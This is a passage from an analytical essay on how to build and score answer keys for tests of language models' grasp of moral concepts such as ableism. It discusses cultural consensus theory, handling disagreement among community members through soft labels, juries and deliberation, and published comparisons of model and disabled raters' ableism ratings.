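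Equal difficulty is the least realistic of these assumptions, because a good test deliberately mixes plain cases with borderline ones. Suppose every member knows the answer to 80 plain cases out of 100 and guesses on the other 20. Any two members will match on about 90 cases, which gives each an estimated competence of about 0.89. If three members then split two to one on a hard case, the estimated odds in favour of the majority's answer are about 18 to 1, even though all three were guessing. Romney and colleagues report that the method coped well with questions of unequal difficulty in simulations, but they also advise against relying too heavily on the answer to any particular question. In a moral concept test, the hard cases are often the most informative about a model. The designer can use the pilot interviews to decide which cases are hard, and analyse those separately. Choosing them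 afterwards because members had split on them would be a mistake, since that would guarantee low agreement.

Independence means that, apart from what the shared key explains, one member's answers don't help to predict another's. Members may still have discussed ableism with each other, and without such discussions there might be no shared concept to test. But members violate independence if they confer about the cases or if they picked up the same mistake on the same diversity course. The theory treats a shared mistake the same as shared knowledge, so it would give these members a high competence and extra weight.

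Guesses can also lean towards one answer. Someone who isn't sure whether a remark is ableist may feel that "yes" is safer. If three people know nothing about the concept and say "yes" at random 90% of the time, each pair will match on 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²), and the formula will give all three a competence of 0.8. Romney and colleagues' remedy is to replace match rates with covariance, which measures whether two people tend to say "yes" to the *same* cases. For these three people it would be about zero. But covariance is sensitive to the proportion of cases for which the right answer is "yes". If the two methods give very different competences, a lean towards one answer is a likely reason.

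### Checking for a single key

If members share one key and the other assumptions hold, a single competence for each member should explain all their agreement, apart from noise. To check this, the designer makes a square table of the corrected match rate, 2 × P(match) − 1, for every pair of members. Each entry should be roughly the product of the two members' competences. Factor analysis finds the list of numbers, one per member, whose products come closest to reproducing the table, then a second list that best reproduces what is left over, and so on. Each list has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the table it accounts for. If there is one key, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the second, and every number in the first list should be positive.

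Romney and colleagues only required the first eigenvalue to be several times the second. In their general knowledge test, it was about five times as large (13.95 against 2.71). Researchers later settled on a minimum ratio of 3 to 1. More recently, *N of questions* recommends at least 4 to 1, along with an average competence of at least 0.5 and few negative values, and work with newer versions of the model suggests that 5 to 1 may be the lowest safe ratio. Lacy and Snodgrass (2016) offer an alternative to the ratio in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*.

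The check can show that people don't share a belief they were assumed to share. Many writers had assumed that people in Latin America agree about which illnesses need "hot" medicines and which need "cold" ones. Weller asked people in a Guatemalan town to sort 27 diseases this way, and also by whether they were contagious. On contagion, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%. All 24 people said that measles was contagious and arthritis wasn't. On hot and cold, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative values. Romney and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the other 12 and still found no single key. They concluded that these people had no coherent set of shared beliefs about hot and cold, even though all of them could answer the questions. An ableism test could produce a similar result.

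Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. Imagine 20 members in two camps of ten, each with its own key, and let s be the share of cases on which the two keys agree. If everyone knows their own camp's key equally well, the ratio of the eigenvalues (leaving noise aside) is simply

s / (1 − s)

Two camps therefore just reach a ratio of 3 to 1 if they disagree on a quarter of the cases, and 5 to 1 if they disagree on a sixth. If the camps had 12 and 8 members and disagreed on a fifth of the cases, the ratio would be above 4 and everyone's value would be positive. The key would then contain the larger camp's answers to the disputed cases, typically with odds of thousands to one in their favour. If the designer had happened to recruit more people from the other camp, the key would have contained the opposite answers to those cases with equal certainty.

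This could happen with ableism if most autistic members and most wheelchair users agreed on nearly everything except a few kinds of remark. The designer can look for it by comparing match rates within and between groups, and some versions of the theory estimate several keys at once. For example, in *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, Gürkan and Suchow (2024) found four keys among 2,105 American adults.

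A high ratio also doesn't show that people answered independently. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) describes a system in which a language model plays four people from each of 20 countries. The researchers had each set of four answer 310 moral dilemmas and applied the 3 to 1 rule. All 20 countries passed easily, with a median ratio of about 23. But the four "people" were one model following different instructions, and they gave the same answer about 95% of the time. The ratio probably reflects that model more than it reflects a culture. Real members who had all learned the concept from one website could produce a misleadingly high ratio in the same way.

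### How many members are enough

The designer needs fewer members when they are better informed. Romney and colleagues calculated the minimum number for yes/no questions, given the members' average competence, the confidence the designer wants in each answer, and the proportion of questions that should reach that confidence. With an average competence of 0.7, nine members are enough to determine the answers to 95% of the questions at 0.99 confidence. With an average competence of 0.5, 29 members are needed to determine the answers to 95% of the questions at 0.999 confidence.

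The figure of 29 is easy to check. A member with a competence of 0.5 gives the group's answer 75% of the time, so each vote for an answer multiplies the odds that it is the group's by 3. A lead of seven votes makes those odds 3⁷, or 2,187 to 1, which is a probability of just over 0.999. With 29 members, a seven-vote lead is a split of 18 to 11, and the chance that at least 18 members give the group's answer is about 96%.

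The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to work out how long a test has to be, gives a similar number. It treats members as though they were questions on a test. If the average correlation between two members is r, the correlation between the average answer of k members and the true answers is

√( kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) )

The average correlation between members' answers is roughly the square of their average competence, so a competence of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of 0.25. At that level, it takes about 28 members for their combined answers to correlate at 0.95 with the true answers, and the usual recommendation is 30. Agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because both start from the same guess about competence and assume there is one set of true answers.

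That guess may be too high for ableism. When the answers divide evenly between "yes" and "no", Fleiss' kappa equals the average corrected match rate, so its square root is roughly the average competence. The kappas of 0.175 to 0.396 in Smith and colleagues' first study would imply an average competence of about 0.42 to 0.63, or higher if the answers were unevenly divided. Romney and colleagues stop their calculations at an average competence of 0.5 because they think the model probably doesn't apply when the average correlation between people is much below 0.3. At the lower end of Smith and colleagues' range, recruiting more members may not help, because there may be no single key to estimate.

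These minimums apply to each key separately, so a designer who wants one key for blind people's judgments and another for deaf people's needs about 30 blind people and 30 deaf people. Meeting the minimums doesn't make up for narrow recruitment.

### When the dissenter is right

In this theory, "competence" measures how close a member's answers are to the group's, so the name is misleading. Suppose most members share a key for 100 remarks and have a competence of 0.8. Grace agrees with the key on 80 of the remarks. On the other 20, which most members consider harmless, she notices low expectations hidden in friendly wording and calls the remarks ableist. Because she matches the key 80% of the time, her competence is about 0.6. Tom knows the answer to 60 of the remarks and guesses on the other 40, getting about half of those right. He therefore also matches about 80% of the key and gets the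 same competence score as Grace.

Grace may be the most perceptive person in the sample, but the theory doesn't account for people like her, because in the model a member either knows the group's answer or guesses. Romney and colleagues acknowledge that the method works poorly when people "know" other answers. They consider this probably a good thing, since a coherent culture couldn't exist if everyone had idiosyncratic views. That is reasonable for the names of plants or the causes of measles, but less so for a concept such as ableism, which people have extended by persuading each other that things they used to accept were wrong.

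Psychologists have had a similar argument about tests of emotional intelligence. The best known is the MSCEIT, which John Mayer, Peter Salovey and David Caruso published in 2002. One of its tasks is to judge which emotions a photographed face expresses. Under consensus scoring, the credit for an answer is the share of a large sample who chose it. If 70% of the sample saw no anger in a face and 10% saw a trace of it, a test-taker who sees a trace earns 0.10, even if the person in the photograph was angry. Critics object that because the most common answer always earns the most credit, the test can't contain questions that only unusually perceptive people get right, and so can't identify anyone who understands emotions better than most.

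Defenders reply that experts and the public largely agree. For the MSCEIT, a key based on the answers of 21 emotion researchers gave people much the same scores as the public's key. Peter Legree, Joseph Psotka and colleagues reported in 2005 that in several fields, keys from experts and from large general samples correlated at 0.72 to 0.95. This is good evidence that consensus scoring works for most questions. But the correlation over a whole test can be high even if experts and the public disagree about the few difficult questions on which an expert would stand out.

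An emotion test can sometimes settle the correct answer by asking the person in the photograph how she felt. Ableism has no close equivalent, since even the target of a remark can be mistaken about whether it was ableist. The designer can instead look at where a low-scoring member disagrees with the key. Tom will disagree on all kinds of remark and in both directions, while Grace disagrees only on friendly remarks that she calls ableist and others don't. A pattern like hers is a reason to show her explanations to other members and see whether they take back their verdicts. If they do, the key needs correcting.

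Any such flaw also affects models' scores. A model that gave the same answers as Grace would lose 20 marks out of 100, while one that always gave the most common answer would lose none.

### An application to language models

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, used the theory to compare language models with the public in ten countries. The human answers came from the World Values Survey, which covers religion, politics, morality and other matters. They asked ten models, using six prompts, how someone from each country would respond, and treated each combination of model and prompt as one respondent, for 60 in total. They then estimated one consensus from the people and another from the models, and counted how often the two matched.

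On ethical values, the models' consensus matched the human one on 34% of the questions in "multi-culture" countries (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States) and 50% in "single-culture" ones (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands). This difference may well be due to chance, since each group had only five countries and the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of topics tested. On religious values, the models' consensus matched on 100% of the questions in multi-culture countries and 80% in single-culture ones.

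Both figures for ethical values look poor, but they are hard to interpret because of how the researchers counted matches. They took the weighted average of the human answers and of the models' answers, rounded each to a whole number, and counted a match only if the two numbers were the same. The survey's moral questions mostly ask how justifiable something is, such as divorce or dodging a fare, on a scale from 1 to 10. Averages that round to 6 and 7 count as a failure, just as 2 and 9 would. Topics with shorter scales are easier to match by luck. An average can also be an answer that hardly anyone gave. If half the people in a country say 1 and half say 10, the "consensus" is 5.5 before rounding.

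The weights have another problem. In the original theory, a negative value in the first list is a warning that someone's answers run against the group's. Pothugunta and Lalor drop the minus signs when they calculate competence, so a person who consistently tends to disagree with her neighbours can count as highly competent. They don't say how many people this affected.

In their results, the models often agreed with each other more than people did, which the researchers describe as a loss of human diversity. On ethical values, however, the models agreed with each other less than people did in both groups of countries. This may only reflect the choice of models, which ranged from small ones such as Phi-3 to GPT-4o and are all well behind current systems. The 60 sets of answers also aren't independent, because each of the ten models produced six of them, and models trained on much the same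 text probably share many of their mistakes.

The larger obstacle to applying these results to moral concept tests is that a country isn't a community defined by its use of a concept. A woman in Osaka who says that divorce is justifiable is giving her own opinion, and she doesn't lack knowledge if most Japanese people disagree. Romney and colleagues intended their theory for shared beliefs and explicitly excluded personal preferences. This is another reason for the designer of an ableism test to keep members' judgments about what counts as ableism separate from their preferences.

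Pothugunta and Lalor also analysed the models' and people's answers together to estimate each model's competence. On some topics, models scored higher than the average person. They rightly warn against reading this as better cultural knowledge. Individuals vary around the typical answer, so a model that always gives the typical answer will be closer to the consensus than most people.

In a moral concept test, the designer should estimate the key from members' answers alone. The survey had so many respondents that 60 extra rows of answers from language models could hardly have changed the human consensus. But if a designer added 60 such rows to the answers of 29 disabled people, the key would be based largely on the answers of the models it was then used to score.

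## What should be done when members disagree?

Cultural consensus theory treats members who depart from the group's answer as guessing, which is implausible when nearly all members disagree with one another. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) reports disagreement on that scale about reclaimed slurs, which are words of abuse that some of their targets now use among themselves with pride or affection. The 21 participants identified as Black, LGBTQIA+ or women. Each chose a word that their own community had reclaimed (the n-word, the f-word or the b-word), read 100 social media posts containing it, and answered seven questions about each post, such as whether the word was derogatory there and whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech.

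Agreement among raters was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word. In interviews, seven of the raters traced their views to their upbringing, the countries they knew and the communities they had joined since. One trans interviewee met the study's criterion for membership but felt like an outsider, and had not reclaimed the f-word because it seemed to belong to gay men who aren't trans. Chance and colleagues conclude that community membership isn't enough to make people's labels a reliable answer key, and that the disagreement reflects how communities understand these words and isn't just noise.

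One good example is enough to support the first conclusion, and this is probably one, though it is weaker than the alphas suggest. The three alphas appear to be averages over all seven questions, including an optional one on which agreement was close to zero. Alpha ranged from 0.19 to 0.33 on whether a post was derogatory. Only six to nine people rated each word, and the paper is inconsistent about which word had nine raters, though its tables suggest it was the b-word. The researchers recruited through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, so the raters probably had more education than most members and had thought more about content moderation.

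The raters also saw only the text of each post, and the instructions advised them not to look anything up. One post mentioned people wanting "a lemonade moment", which one rater took to be about Beyoncé and another thought was nonsense. The instructions also told raters to answer from their own reactions rather than as representatives of their communities. That suits a study of personal differences, but someone designing a moral concept test wants to know how members use a word, so they would have to ask for something closer to the opposite. These results therefore don't show that Black or LGBTQIA+ people lack a shared concept of what is derogatory.

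### Why members disagree

The second conclusion, that the disagreement isn't just noise, is harder to establish. Members may give different answers because some were careless, the case leaves out something they need to know, they understood the question differently, or they disagree about the concept itself. Only the last of these makes a case a contested item, which is a test case on which informed members give different answers for reasons they stand by.

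Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a statistical model that separates causes like these. In their model, the answer that member i gives to case j on occasion t depends on

f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ)

Here μⱼ is the interpretation of case j that members share, and δᵢⱼ is a lasting difference in how member i interprets it. The other terms cover ambiguity that affects everyone (βⱼ), a member's general strictness or leniency (ρᵢ), and momentary lapses (σᵢⱼₜ). A real dispute belongs in δ, missing context mostly in β, and carelessness mostly in σ. A member who takes "ableist" to mean "at all insensitive" will say yes too often throughout the test, so the misreading would appear in ρ as strictness. It is impossible to separate δ from σ if each member judges each case only once, as in Chance and colleagues' study.

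Asking the same members again helps show how much of their disagreement comes from lapses. Suppose members give the same answer twice on 90% of cases, but any two members match on only 60%. If they all held the same views and differed only through lapses, two members would also match on about 90%. Lapses therefore explain roughly 10 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement, and the other 30 need another explanation.

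*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) added written explanations to this method. Four annotators judged, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one answer, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's answers and explanations without names, and judged whether each made sense. They no longer endorsed about 11% of their own answers. Agreement between annotators (alpha) was 0.35 at first, 0.50 without those answers, and 0.69 when the researchers kept only answers that at least two of the other three annotators had approved.

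Some of that improvement is automatic, because removing unpopular answers leaves the popular ones. But after people had checked their own work, the pairs still had 1.5 different answers each on average, so carelessness didn't explain all the disagreement. The two checks also rejected different answers. One text said that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents. An annotator decided that this contradicted a price of "as much as $5", but later rejected that answer, although two colleagues thought it made sense. For a moral concept test, it is safer to have members check their own answers, because peer checking lets a majority delete a dissenter's considered view. The designer should also ask members again before showing them anyone's reasons. Otherwise, answers changed by persuasion will look like corrected mistakes.

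When Chew and colleagues applied their model to these data, departures from the consensus varied more between sentence pairs than between people (standard deviations of 0.74 between pairs and 0.30 between people, on the model's scale). Whether annotators later rejected their own answers depended almost entirely on the person (1.19 between people and 0.05 between pairs). These estimates are rough because they are based on four people, but they suggest that not every departure from the consensus is an error.

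The designer can test whether missing context is responsible by adding it and checking whether agreement improves. Chance and colleagues did this in a small way by asking raters about each post twice, first supposing that its author belonged to the community in question and then that they didn't. For the n-word, the share of answers in favour of reporting the post rose from 24% for authors inside the community to 54% for authors outside it. But raters didn't agree much better once they knew what to suppose. Alpha was 0.17 for authors inside the community and −0.06 for authors outside it. The author's identity clearly mattered to the raters, but its absence wasn't the main reason they disagreed. They may have needed other facts, such as that one post was paraphrasing a song.

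Interviews are the best way to find out whether raters read a question differently. One of Chance and colleagues' interviewees had lost a Facebook Marketplace account for having the word "trans" in their profile, and distrusted automated moderation. If asked whether a machine should report a post, someone with that experience could easily say no even if they thought the post was hateful. Another rater who also thought it was hateful might say yes. They would appear to disagree about hate speech when they disagreed only about moderation. Asking separately whether the post is hateful and whether a machine should report it would show this.

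If members still disagree after the designer has asked them again, supplied the missing facts and checked how they understood the question, the disagreement is probably about the concept. The designer of a small test won't have the resources to do all this for every case, but can do it for the twenty or thirty that divide members most.

### Repairing or dropping the case

How the designer changes a disputed case should depend on why members disagree. If they lacked a fact, the designer can add it. If the answer depends on whether the speaker is disabled, the designer can write one version with a disabled speaker and another with a non-disabled speaker. These changes assume that members would agree if they knew more, so the designer should collect new judgments to test that assumption. An added detail can also settle the dispute in favour of one side. Suppose members disagree about whether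 well-meant pity is ableist. If the designer adds that the speaker "looked down on" the disabled person, members will agree, but the case will no longer test whether well-meant pity is ableist.

Dropping a case is reasonable if members can't make sense of it, as with the posts in which the f-word meant cigarettes or the b-word meant a dog. But dropping cases because members disagree can remove most of what the test is meant to cover. Chance and colleagues' raters were unanimous about the type of reclamation in only 3% to 7% of posts, and in almost all of those they agreed that the slur was *not* reclaimed. A designer who kept only the unanimous posts would have almost no examples of reclaimed language. Dropping contested cases also discards the judgments of members on both sides, including any who were right.

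### Majority votes and two-flag rules

A majority vote gives every case a definite answer. The mathematical argument for it is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which assumes that there is a right answer, that each voter is more likely than not to find it, and that voters make their mistakes independently. The first assumption is doubtful for a contested case. A majority vote also repeatedly overrules any minority that consistently sees something others don't. For example, if deaf members are a fifth of the sample and judge remarks about sign language differently from everyone else, they will lose every vote on those remarks.

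When a community is closely divided, the majority answer can also depend on which members are sampled. If 60% of a whole community would call a remark ableist, a random sample of 15 members will have a majority for "not ableist" about 21% of the time. A model that calls the remark ableist would then be marked wrong, even though most of the community would agree with it.

To protect minorities, the designer could instead count a remark as ableist if at least two members flag it, and researchers have scored models against a key of this kind. The rule assumes that a flag is much better evidence than a failure to flag, which is plausible when harm is easy to miss. But now suppose that 15 members judge a harmless phrase, and that each flags it idly, for no reason they would stand by, 10% of the time. The chance that nobody flags it is 0.9¹⁵, or 0.206, and the chance that exactly one person does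 is 15 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁴, or 0.343. So the rule marks the phrase as ableist with probability

1 − 0.206 − 0.343 = 0.451

which is 45% of the time. With 30 members it would be 82%, so recruiting more people makes this key worse.

Requiring five flags would reduce the 45% to about 1%. But if 20% of members sincerely object to a remark, the chance that at least five of the 15 will flag it is only 16%, compared with 83% for at least two. It would be better to ask the people who flagged a phrase to judge it again, and count only the flags they repeat. If idle flags are random, a member will flag a harmless phrase twice only 1% of the time, and the two-flag rule will then mark it about 1% of the time. Members who sincerely object will mostly repeat their flags, so the rule will still detect nearly as many of the remarks that a minority objects to.

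Even with this improvement, two members can overrule thirteen. With reclaimed words, the overruled members are those who use the word affectionately and see nothing wrong with it. They also lose the most if a platform deletes their posts.

The choice of rule can determine whether a model appears accurate. Chance and colleagues compared their raters' judgments with scores from Perspective API, a Google tool that rates how hostile a comment is. For posts containing the n-word, assuming a Black author, the tool's scores were 0.74 from a key based on majority vote but only 0.27 from a key that flagged a post if any rater did (0 is a perfect match). The tool had scored all of these posts at 0.40 or higher, so it was closer to the key that flagged more of them.

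### Soft labels

The designer can keep the disagreement in the answer key by using soft labels, which record the distribution of members' judgments, such as "60% ableist, 40% not", instead of a single verdict. A model can then give its own distribution, either by estimating what share of members would say yes or by answering the same question many times.

A model's answers can be scored by Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the model's distribution and the members' over all possible answers. For a yes/no question, it runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2. Suppose members split 60 to 40 on whether a remark is ableist, model A is certain that it is, and model B gives "ableist" a probability of 45%.

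| | "Ableist" | "Not ableist" | Score by majority | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 60% | 40% | | |
| Model A | 100% | 0% | Right | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
| Model B | 45% | 55% | Wrong | 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3 |

Model A scores higher against the majority label, and model B scores higher against the soft label. The majority result is more informative for a filter that must either delete a comment or leave it up, while the soft-label result is more informative for a writing assistant, which could usefully warn its user that many disabled people would object.

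Soft labels require more members than majority verdicts. With 15 members and a true share of 60%, the observed share could easily fall between 35% and 85%, so we couldn't be sure from this one case that model B was wrong. These errors partly cancel over many cases, but a designer who wants to draw conclusions about a particular case needs closer to 100 members, which narrows the range to about 50% to 70%.

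The longest-running project on scoring models this way is Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi), a series of competitions that began in 2021. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third, in which 15 teams predicted people's judgments about sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. One task was to predict the soft label for each item, and the other was to predict each annotator's answer. For ratings on a scale, the organisers used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far a model's probabilities would have to move along the scale to match people's ratings. If all the members answer 6, a model that puts all its probability on 7 is off by one point, and a model that puts it all on 2 is off by four.

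The systems learned a little about disagreement. On irony, the best team had an average Manhattan distance of 0.422, compared with 0.518 for a baseline that gave every post the same distribution. It wrongly predicted individuals' answers 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that always gave the most common answer. All the best systems used some information about the annotators. The winning team gained a lot from annotators' earlier ratings and almost nothing from their demographics. Orlikowski and colleagues had found much the same with other data, although another team in the competition did benefit from nationality and ethnicity. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't measure whether a system can predict the answers of people who weren't in its training data. None of the four datasets concerned a moral concept.

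Using soft labels assumes that the disagreement is worth predicting. If the 40% had misread the case, model B scored better by matching a mistake, so the checks for carelessness and missing context have to come first. Soft labels include every member's judgment, but they can still obscure a small group's view. If wheelchair users are a tenth of the sample and all of them object to a remark that nobody else minds, the soft label is "10% ableist", the same as if a random tenth of the sample had flagged the remark carelessly.

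### Separate keys and chosen juries

If the same members always disagree with the rest, the designer can give each group its own key. The check for a single key, described above, may already have shown that one isn't enough. Royce Anders and William Batchelder's 2012 version of cultural consensus theory estimates several keys and infers from the answers which members share each one. *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses* (Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder, 2014) and *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) extend this method to ratings on a scale. Grouping members by their answers is better than sorting them by diagnosis in advance, because people who agree about ableism may not share a disability.

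*Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) uses leadership as an example. Some people see a leader as authoritative and decisive, and others as someone who includes everyone in decisions. An average of the two views might describe a leader that neither group would recognise. The paper's model, like the 2014 model it builds on, assumes that each person answers from only one key. A woman who is both blind and autistic may agree with most blind members about offers of help and with most autistic members about the word "disorder". The model has to put her in one group and treat her answers that differ from that group's key as errors. It also merges groups too small to support their own key into larger ones.

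When two separate keys differ on a yes/no question, every answer matches one of them, so a model that gets credit for matching either key can't get that question wrong. The designer should tell the model whose judgment to give, or score all of its answers against each key and report both results.

Another option is to choose whose judgments count for each case. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a system to predict how each individual in a large dataset would rate the toxicity of a comment. The user specifies a jury, such as six men and six women divided equally between four ethnic groups. The system then draws matching people from the dataset, predicts their ratings, and repeats this for 100 juries to reach a decision. When 16 moderators of online communities specified their own juries, an average of 13.6% of decisions differed from a standard classifier's. On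 the comments whose classification differed, 46.4% of pairs of raters disagreed, compared with 37.2% on the rest.

We can't attribute all of those changes to the choice of jurors. The two systems had different designs, and the new one was also better at predicting ordinary average ratings, so some decisions might have changed regardless of who was on the jury. An answer key would still need verdicts from real members.

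Whoever picks a jury has to know whose judgment matters most. Sometimes this is clear, as with a remark about guide dogs, where it makes sense to give blind members most of the seats. But anyone without a seat has no say, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a user could exclude a relevant group, deliberately or not, or choose racist jurors and get a racist classifier. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting people challenge it. In a moral concept test, the designer should also fix the composition before seeing any answers, to avoid the temptation to choose the jury that gives the expected verdict.

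### Asking members to predict each other's answers

Voting rules can't help when most members miss something that a few have noticed. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) addresses this by asking people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. In the simple version for yes/no questions, the key is the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if it loses the vote.

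Suppose a friendly remark is ableist but sounds harmless to most people. Every member knows that such remarks sound harmless to 80% of people when they are harmless and to 70% when they are ableist. Before hearing the remark, members think the two possibilities equally likely. A member who hears it as harmless concludes that it probably is (0.8 / 1.5, or 53%) and predicts that 75.3% of people will say so. A member who hears it as ableist thinks it has a 40% chance of being harmless and predicts that 74% will call it harmless. The average prediction is about 75%, but only 70% say "harmless". "Ableist" gets 30% of the vote when people expected about 25%, so the rule correctly chooses it.

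McCoy and Prelec tested their full statistical model on problems whose correct answers could be established, such as estimating art prices and diagnosing skin lesions. The method assumes that a correct answer exists and that people share the background knowledge needed to make sensible predictions. Otherwise, it produces strange results. McCoy and Prelec mention an experiment in which students said whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". About half said yes. Those students predicted that 61% of others would agree to wear it, and those who said no predicted 30%. The average prediction was therefore about 45%, which makes "yes" more popular than predicted and so the correct answer by the simple rule, even though the question has no correct answer.

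A dispute among disabled people over the word "crip" could be more like the sign than the skin lesion. The rule would then favour whichever side people happened to underestimate. It can overrule the majority, but it also works against a minority whose views are well known, because people already expect its share of the vote. A designer can still use the rule to find cases worth discussing. If "ableist" gets many more votes than members predicted, some members may have noticed something the others would accept once they heard it.

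### Deliberation

Unlike the voting rules, discussion lets members hear each other's reasons. This suits concepts that people have extended by persuading one another. Using it assumes that good reasons change people's minds more than confidence or status does. It also leaves out the views of members who speak least, who in a discussion about ableism may well include people who use communication aids, tire quickly or find groups difficult.

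Members should first judge the cases alone, because the designer can't recover their original views after a discussion, and cultural consensus theory requires independent answers. They should then exchange written reasons without names and judge the cases alone again. Weber-Genzel and colleagues' second round is a good model for this, provided that members first repeat their judgments without seeing the reasons. If nearly everyone comes to accept one answer, it can go into the key. If two groups read each other's reasons and keep their own verdicts, the designer has good evidence that the item is contested and should record it as a soft label, with each side's reasons.

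### Is knowing the disputes part of having the concept?

Disagreement makes the key harder to write, but W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) suggests that it might also be part of what a model should know. Gallie discusses concepts such as art and democracy, whose proper use people dispute endlessly and reasonably. Such a concept is evaluative, and it covers something with several parts that people can rank differently. One person judges a democracy mainly by whether voters can remove a government, and another by how equal its citizens are. Gallie adds that each side recognises that others contest its use of the concept, and defends that use against theirs.

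Ableism seems to have much of this structure. When a stranger tells a wheelchair user that she is an inspiration, one member may give most weight to the kind intention and another to the low expectations behind it. This suggests an argument:

1. People who fully understand a contested concept know roughly where its users disagree and why.
2. Some disputes about ableism are of this kind.
3. So a model that gives the majority verdict on every case, with no idea that members dispute some of them, lacks part of what its best-informed users understand.

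The first premise should not be stronger than that. A disabled teenager who has never heard anyone defend the word "crip" may still have the concept of ableism, and it would be unfair to expect more of a model than of her. Gallie also requires the rival uses to descend from an original example that all sides accept, and it isn't clear what that example would be for ableism. But the argument requires only that members disagree about how much different considerations matter and know that they disagree.

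One objection to giving models credit for recognizing disagreement among members is that it excuses vague answers. "Some disabled people might find this offensive, while others might not" is true of almost any remark, so a test that gives a model credit for saying it about everything rewards evasion.

Soft labels penalize this kind of vagueness only if the test contains enough plain cases. Suppose members are unanimous on 80 cases and divided 60 to 40 on another 20. A model that answers "50–50" on every case has a Manhattan distance of 1 on the plain cases and 0.2 on the contested ones, for an average of 0.84. A model that gives the majority verdict with complete certainty has distances of 0 and 0.8, for an average of 0.16. If the test contained only contested cases, however, the vague model would score much better. The designer should therefore report the two kinds of case separately. A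 combined score would also hide how poorly the certain model predicts the split on contested cases.

Asking the model for a verdict first also helps. Members say that a remark is or isn't ableist rather than giving percentages, so a model that can only predict how members would vote isn't using the concept as they do. After giving its verdict, the model can estimate how members would divide and explain what each side would say. Members from each side can then judge whether the explanation is specific enough to represent their reasons fairly.

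The designer can ask members to make the same estimates and compare the model's with theirs. Each group of students in the "Repent" sign study overestimated how many people would answer as it did. If disabled people are equally poor at predicting where other disabled people disagree, it would be odd to say that a model lacks their concept because it does no better.

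## How have models' judgments compared with community members' so far?

A few studies of ableism and reclaimed slurs have compared models' judgments with community members'. Companies have since replaced all the models tested, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. The studies still show that the same model can look good or bad depending on whether researchers compare average ratings, individual cases, explanations or readers' preferences.

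### Average ratings

Phutane and colleagues found most of their 200 comments by searching Twitter and Reddit for posts from 2019 to 2024 in which disabled people called out ableism. They added remarks that disabled people had reported in earlier research. Of the 175 comments they classed as ableist, 62 were openly hateful and 113 were what they called implicit, such as telling someone she is brave for living with a disability. The 25 non-ableist comments either had nothing to do with disability or described the writer's own experience of it.

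They then recruited 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people through Prolific, a survey platform. Each person rated up to ten comments for toxicity (roughly, how hostile a comment is) and for ableism, on scales from 1 to 10. Four language models rated every comment in 20 separate trials, and the researchers averaged the results. These are the average ableism ratings, with the difference between the two kinds of comment added:

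| | Ableist comments | Non-ableist comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled raters | 7.15 | 2.23 | 4.92 |
| Non-disabled raters | 6.19 | 2.25 | 3.94 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.73 | 2.61 | 5.12 |
| Llama 3.1 | 7.34 | 3.21 | 4.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.23 | 3.62 | 4.61 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.49 | 1.78 | 3.71 |

On the ableist comments, GPT-4 and Llama did not differ significantly from disabled raters, while Gemini scored significantly lower and Claude significantly higher. On the non-ableist comments, Claude and Llama scored significantly higher than disabled raters. (An appendix contradicts the main text by marking GPT-4's scores on the ableist comments as significantly different, but the p-value of 0.000 printed there can't be right for a Z of 2.23.)

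Non-disabled raters scored the non-ableist comments almost exactly as disabled raters did, but scored the ableist ones about a point lower. Claude scored both kinds of comment between 1.1 and 1.4 points higher than disabled raters did. That looks more like general strictness than a misunderstanding of ableism, and subtracting about 1.2 points from all of Claude's scores would remove most of the difference.

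The raters also read definitions of toxicity and ableism, which the researchers deliberately withheld from the models to see how they would do unaided. The prompt did describe each model as a system for identifying "harmful and toxic speech", which may have encouraged it to find some. A gap between a model and the disabled raters could therefore come from the different instructions. To test this, the researchers could have withheld the definitions from half the raters or rerun the models with them.

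### Matching case by case

A model's ratings can have the same average as members' ratings but differ on every comment. For example, if members give one comment a 9 and another a 3, a model that gives them a 3 and a 9 has the same average. A rank correlation can reveal this disagreement because it measures how closely the model's ordering of the comments matches the members'. It is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

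Phutane and colleagues report the models' rank correlations with disabled raters for toxicity but not for ableism. On the ableist comments, where disabled raters' average toxicity rating was 7.07, the results were:

| | Average toxicity | Distance from disabled raters' average | Rank correlation with disabled raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 0.16 | 0.475 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 0.57 | 0.455 |
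| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 0.79 | 0.362 |
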